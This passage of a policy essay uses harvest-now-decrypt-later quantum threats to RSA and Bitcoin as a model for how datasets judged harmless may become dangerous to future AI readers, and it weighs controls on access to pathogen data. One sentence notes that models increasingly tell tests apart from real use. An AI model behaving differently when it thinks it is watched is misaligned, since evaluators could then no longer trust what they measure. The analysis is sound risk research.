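| One-time-pad ciphertext, after both copies of the pad have burned | A better reader gets no more than a poor one |
| A single reading from a very noisy scale | A better reader gets more, but the ceiling is below the threshold |
| An order to attack a harbour, deciphered after the war | The question is no longer dangerous |
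| Ciphertext from a cipher that nobody ever learns to break | Readers don't improve enough |
| A file whose owner still controls every copy | The owner can withdraw the data |
| A fact that every relevant reader already knows | The data add nothing, though the danger remains |

### Harvest now, decrypt later

Encrypted archives are the best-understood case in which data judged harmless can later become readable. Much of today's internet traffic relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, both public-key methods. No known method lets an ordinary computer break either in a reasonable time, but in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

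Nobody is known to have such a machine, but an eavesdropper can start collecting ciphertext before one exists. SecurityWeek describes this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as stealing encrypted data today to crack it later. Switching to a better cipher does not protect data that has already been stolen.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, gave a short overview of the problem, and a well-known rule of thumb for it bears his name. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to switch to a new cipher, and z the number of years until someone can break the old one. There is exposure if

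x + y > z.

With x = 25, y = 5 and z = 15, the sum is 30 and the exposure is 15 years. This figure applies to the last messages sent under the old cipher. Earlier ones do better:

| When the message is sent | Must stay secret until | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ago | Year 15 | 0 |
| Today | Year 25 | 10 |
| In year 5, just before the switch | Year 30 | 15 |
| After the switch | Depends on the date | 0, if the new cipher holds |

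Switching today would protect all new messages, but not any from the past ten years that somebody has stored. To avoid any exposure, the sender would have had to switch ten years ago. If the switch took 20 years instead of 5, an eavesdropper could read new messages as they were sent during the last five years.

### How large a quantum computer would it take?

Researchers can estimate what a reader would need to break RSA because they know a quantum algorithm that would do it. They can count its operations and calculate how many physical qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) a machine needs to carry them out despite frequent errors.

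The most studied target is RSA-2048, whose public key contains a 2,048-bit product of two primes. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking it would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He made the same assumptions about the hardware as in 2019, so the whole reduction in qubits came from better methods.

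*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate for the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for both targets using a different type of qubit, which rarely suffers one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
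|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 cat qubits | about 1 hour |

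Another group, based in Sydney, estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 with more efficient error correction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called the work serious and the claim plausible, but said he hadn't verified the details.

The numbers in the table aren't directly comparable, because the machines differ. The lowest also relies on hardware that nobody has. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a cat qubit can go about 100 years without the rarer kind of error. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the best time their company, Alice & Bob, has reported is 44 minutes, about a million times too short. If the qubits went an hour without that error, the estimate would rise to about 45,000 qubits. The same report puts the largest array of qubits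 of any kind at 6,100, and that array isn't a working computer for such tasks.

So we still need a forecast of when someone will build a code-breaking quantum computer. Mosca and Piani (2025), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 experts, who thought the timeline had shortened since earlier surveys. Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security* reports that the experts put the probability of such a machine within ten years at 28% to 49%. For data that must stay secret for 25 years, even the lower figure is a strong reason to switch encryption early.

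How exposed an archive is depends on how it was encrypted. The best ordinary method needs about 2¹¹² operations to break RSA-2048, or some 160 million years at 10¹⁸ operations per second, but RSA is vulnerable to Shor's algorithm, which runs on a quantum computer. AES-128, a standard cipher in which sender and recipient share one key, is not. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best general quantum attack on AES-128 still needs about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another. At an optimistic one step per microsecond, that would take 585,000 years. AES protects the archive only if the sender delivered the key safely. If the key was encrypted with RSA, a thief who breaks RSA gets both the key and the message.

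### The dates for switching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for ciphers meant to resist quantum computers in August 2024. Its transition plan, IR 8547, would discourage using RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid them in NIST's standards after 2035, according to March 2026 slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026). Symmetric ciphers such as AES-128 stay approved. In August 2026, NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the plan as a draft from November 2024. NIST expects high-risk systems to switch much earlier than 2035.

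The US government has set firmer dates for its own agencies. In a memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House budget office (OMB) tells them to protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030, digital signatures in 2031 and everything else by 2035. It makes sense to protect key exchange first, because an eavesdropper can store today's key exchange and attack it later, whereas a forged signature is useful only if somebody still accepts that type of signature.

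The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) gives a deadline of 1 January 2027 for new purchases of such systems.

If an agency sends a file encrypted with the old cipher in 2030 and the file has to stay secret for 25 years, the old cipher must remain unbroken until 2055, regardless of the deadline for switching to a new one.

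The new ciphers also rest on judgements about known attacks. Żarski and colleagues point out that calling a cipher "quantum-resistant" doesn't mean anyone has proved it secure against every quantum computer. In 2022 researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, with an ordinary computer. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after somebody published a better attack.

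### Why AI has no equivalent of a qubit count

Even for RSA-2048, the estimated number of qubits needed to break it fell by a factor of about 20 in six years, with no change in the assumed hardware. These estimates describe the best known attack, and a better one may exist, but they are still far more informative than any we have for AI.

| | An archive protected by RSA-2048 | A public dataset and future AI readers |
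|---|---|---|
| Is the answer in the data? | Yes | Often unknown |
| Does anyone know a method for extracting it? | Yes, Shor's algorithm | Usually not |
| What is missing? | A machine of roughly known size | Perhaps computing power, a method, another dataset or an experiment |
| Can the reader check the answer? | Yes, by multiplying two primes | Sometimes only in a laboratory |

We can measure how fast training compute grows, but we can't use that rate to predict when a model will be able to make a particular inference from the data. The filtering experiments came closest, but their estimate of 3.3 years covers only how long it might take a filtered model to match an existing model's average loss on medical papers.

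General forecasts of AI progress don't determine z in Mosca's inequality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. It also describes current abilities as uneven, since leading systems answer expert science questions but struggle with some tasks that look simpler. Tests of today's models are an unreliable starting point too, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. So z could be two years for one dataset and infinite for another, and nobody has a way to calculate it.

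### Restricting biological data before publication

People have done more in biology than in any other field to turn this concern into rules for data. AI models can learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements much as language models learn from text, and some of what they learn about viruses could help someone design a more dangerous one.

Some developers have already left such data out. The training data for ESM3, a model of proteins, excluded viral proteins, and those for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells. Both models performed much worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses. This suggests that the data matter for these models, but as with filtered language models, poor performance today doesn't show what a larger model could infer or how easily someone could add the data later.

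*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that pose particular risks when used with AI. It sorts datasets into Biosecurity Data Levels according to the abilities a model could gain from them, and each level adds further controls. The scheme focuses on new virology data, especially measurements of what particular genetic changes do, and would leave almost all other biological data open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, and compares the controls to those on sensitive health records.

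The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would restrict the AI tools rather than the data, by assigning the tools risk levels and checking who uses them. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly to make data more useful, since American biological data are scattered across databases that don't work well together.

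Yassif, also of NTI, would concentrate on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. This makes sense under the lapse argument, because access controls can fully protect only data that aren't yet public. Yassif calls it an open question whether controls can stay limited to human pathogens or must cover other biological data. This is the central difficulty, because the more a model can infer from related data, the less it helps to restrict only the obviously dangerous data.

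Nobody knows how much time such controls would gain. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* suggests that they could gain "meaningful time", but says that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm it. A useful experiment would adapt the test with an imaginary country to biological models, and measure how much larger a model trained without the restricted data has to be to match one trained with them.

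### When must someone look again?

Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to reassess restrictions on data regularly to refine them. If a judgement that data are harmless can lapse, governments should also reassess the data they left open. Acting on that reassessment is harder, because a government can't take back a public dataset the way it can lift an unnecessary restriction.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 AI companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to update a model's risk report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold and, for their most capable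 models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

These reviews concern models that a company is building or offering. If a new model makes an old dataset dangerous, the model's developer may never have heard of the dataset, and the dataset's publishers may not follow AI research. A rule for data would need its own triggers, which could include a large improvement in the tools that read such data or the release of a related dataset. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post about a report by the US National Academies, describes biological data as the leading indicator of new AI abilities and notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures. If so, the publication of a good dataset in an area where they are scarce would be an early and visible reason to reassess older datasets.

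### Objections to the argument

Someone who wants to produce a pathogen as a weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and much of that skill may not be in any dataset. This is a good objection to treating every lapse as a catastrophe. The first premise makes information a necessary condition for this type of harm, so a judgement that the data are harmless can stay correct after a reader has learned everything in them, as long as something else is missing. But the other barriers can weaken too, and in some cases there aren't any, because matching a medical record to a name or decrypting a diplomatic message is enough to reveal the secret.

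A sufficiently capable reader might also work out the same facts from other sources, in which case restricting the dataset would achieve nothing. BlueDot Impact raises a similar possibility about filtering, that models could assemble hazardous instructions from scientific literature that looks benign. A restriction can still be useful until readers become that capable. Suppose a dangerous design becomes possible in 2028 with the dataset and in 2033 without it. Restricting the dataset gains five years, which may be enough to develop a vaccine or install better detection. Policymakers need to know how long this delay would be, but nobody has measured it for biological data.

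Defenders also improve, and they can often use the same data. BlueDot Impact notes that facts about a virus can help people design a vaccine, so a publisher has to weigh what both sides gain. Whether the defenders' gains offset the attackers' depends on what each side has to do. A new cipher protects future messages, but the owner of a stolen archive can't apply it to the thief's copy. With a pathogen, one attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. But the people who can fix a software flaw may find it first with the help of a better AI reader, and publishing the code could then make everyone safer.

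The most serious practical objection is that almost any data might one day matter, so a rule against publishing such data would halt science. The four premises alone are not enough to meet this objection. They show only that a judgement that data are harmless *can* lapse, which is as true of rainfall tables as of virus experiments. To restrict a particular dataset, someone has to give a reason to think that it bears on a dangerous question and that withholding it would make a difference.

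Restricting only the datasets that experts have reason to suspect can lead to far fewer unnecessary restrictions than restricting everything. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 datasets will become dangerous. Restricting all 10,000 would mean 9,990 unnecessary restrictions. If experts can pick out 100 that include 8 of the dangerous ones, restricting only those 100 would mean 92 unnecessary restrictions. Two dangerous datasets would remain unrestricted, and the experts may do worse than this.

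Even narrow restrictions can do harm at the wrong moment. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Scientists around the world began designing vaccines and tests within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and a committee that took three weeks to approve each request would have done real damage. A workable scheme therefore needs a fast route for emergencies. An impostor could exploit that route, so someone has to decide in advance who may use it.

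Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. With data, restriction is also easier to reverse than publication, since a government that restricts a dataset for a year can still publish it afterwards. But a year's delay also holds back research that would have benefited people, so this argument supports short delays for suspicious data rather than long delays for all data.

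### What the remedies can still do after publication

A publisher can leave a safety margin by requiring that data resist a reader much stronger than any that exists. If readers' capability grows tenfold each year, a 1,000-fold margin lasts three years, and a margin that lasts 25 years must be 10²⁵-fold. A cipher can easily provide that margin, because adding 83 bits to the key multiplies the work of trying every key by about 10²⁵.

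Such margins protect against faster computers but not necessarily against better methods. Lengthening an RSA key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes the best attack on an ordinary computer take about 65,000 times as much work. But the number of error-corrected qubits needed to run Shor's algorithm rises by less than half, from 1,399 to 2,043, according to Gidney's estimates as listed by Żarski and colleagues.

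A publisher can't protect anonymised records by lengthening a key, as with encrypted data, but can remove more detail, which also makes the records less useful, or test them against an attacker who gets extra help. In the artificial interviews, the main difficulty was finding the right name, so a publisher could give the model a list of candidates that includes it to get some idea of what better search could do. After publication, nobody can increase the safety margin, and it lasts only until a reader's abilities exceed it.

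Review dates don't affect copies already in circulation, but a review can still reduce harm by leading a publisher to stop distributing the data, warn the people in them, or ask developers to leave them out of new training sets. Most importantly, it can give people time to make the information useless to anyone who later extracts it. This works for passwords, which people can change if they learn that a thief may soon be able to read an old file of them, but not for a diagnosis or a genome.

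Bitcoin shows both situations. Its ledger is public and cannot be recalled. A quantum computer could use some of the public keys in it to work out the private keys that control the coins. Owners can protect their coins by moving them to a safer type of address once one exists. But Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins in an early format that exposes the public key, and many of these are abandoned or have lost private keys. Nobody can move those to safety, so they remain a "fixed target", in the paper's words. A thief could spend days working out the keys to such coins, but would have only about ten minutes to intercept a new payment.

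Delaying publication works if the question becomes harmless in the meantime or if defenders use the time, but the delay can be much shorter than the publisher hopes. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues withheld the quantum circuits behind their estimate and published only a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. According to Żarski and colleagues, an independent group published a construction that needs similar resources for the main step in June. By late July, an open competition had improved on a reference version of that step by more than 50% on a combined measure of size and number of operations, partly with the help of AI, though the two results use somewhat different accounting. The delay gained about three months, and the announcement that a better attack was possible may have encouraged others to look for one.

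Tiered release leaves the owner the most options if a new model makes the data dangerous. The owner can give sensitive data only to approved researchers, record what they do, and stop access if necessary. This works best if researchers never receive a copy. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health research, lets researchers analyse patients' records without downloading them. The owner can then change the rules for every user at once. If researchers download the data instead, the owner has to rely on each of them to delete their copies, and a single leak makes the data public.
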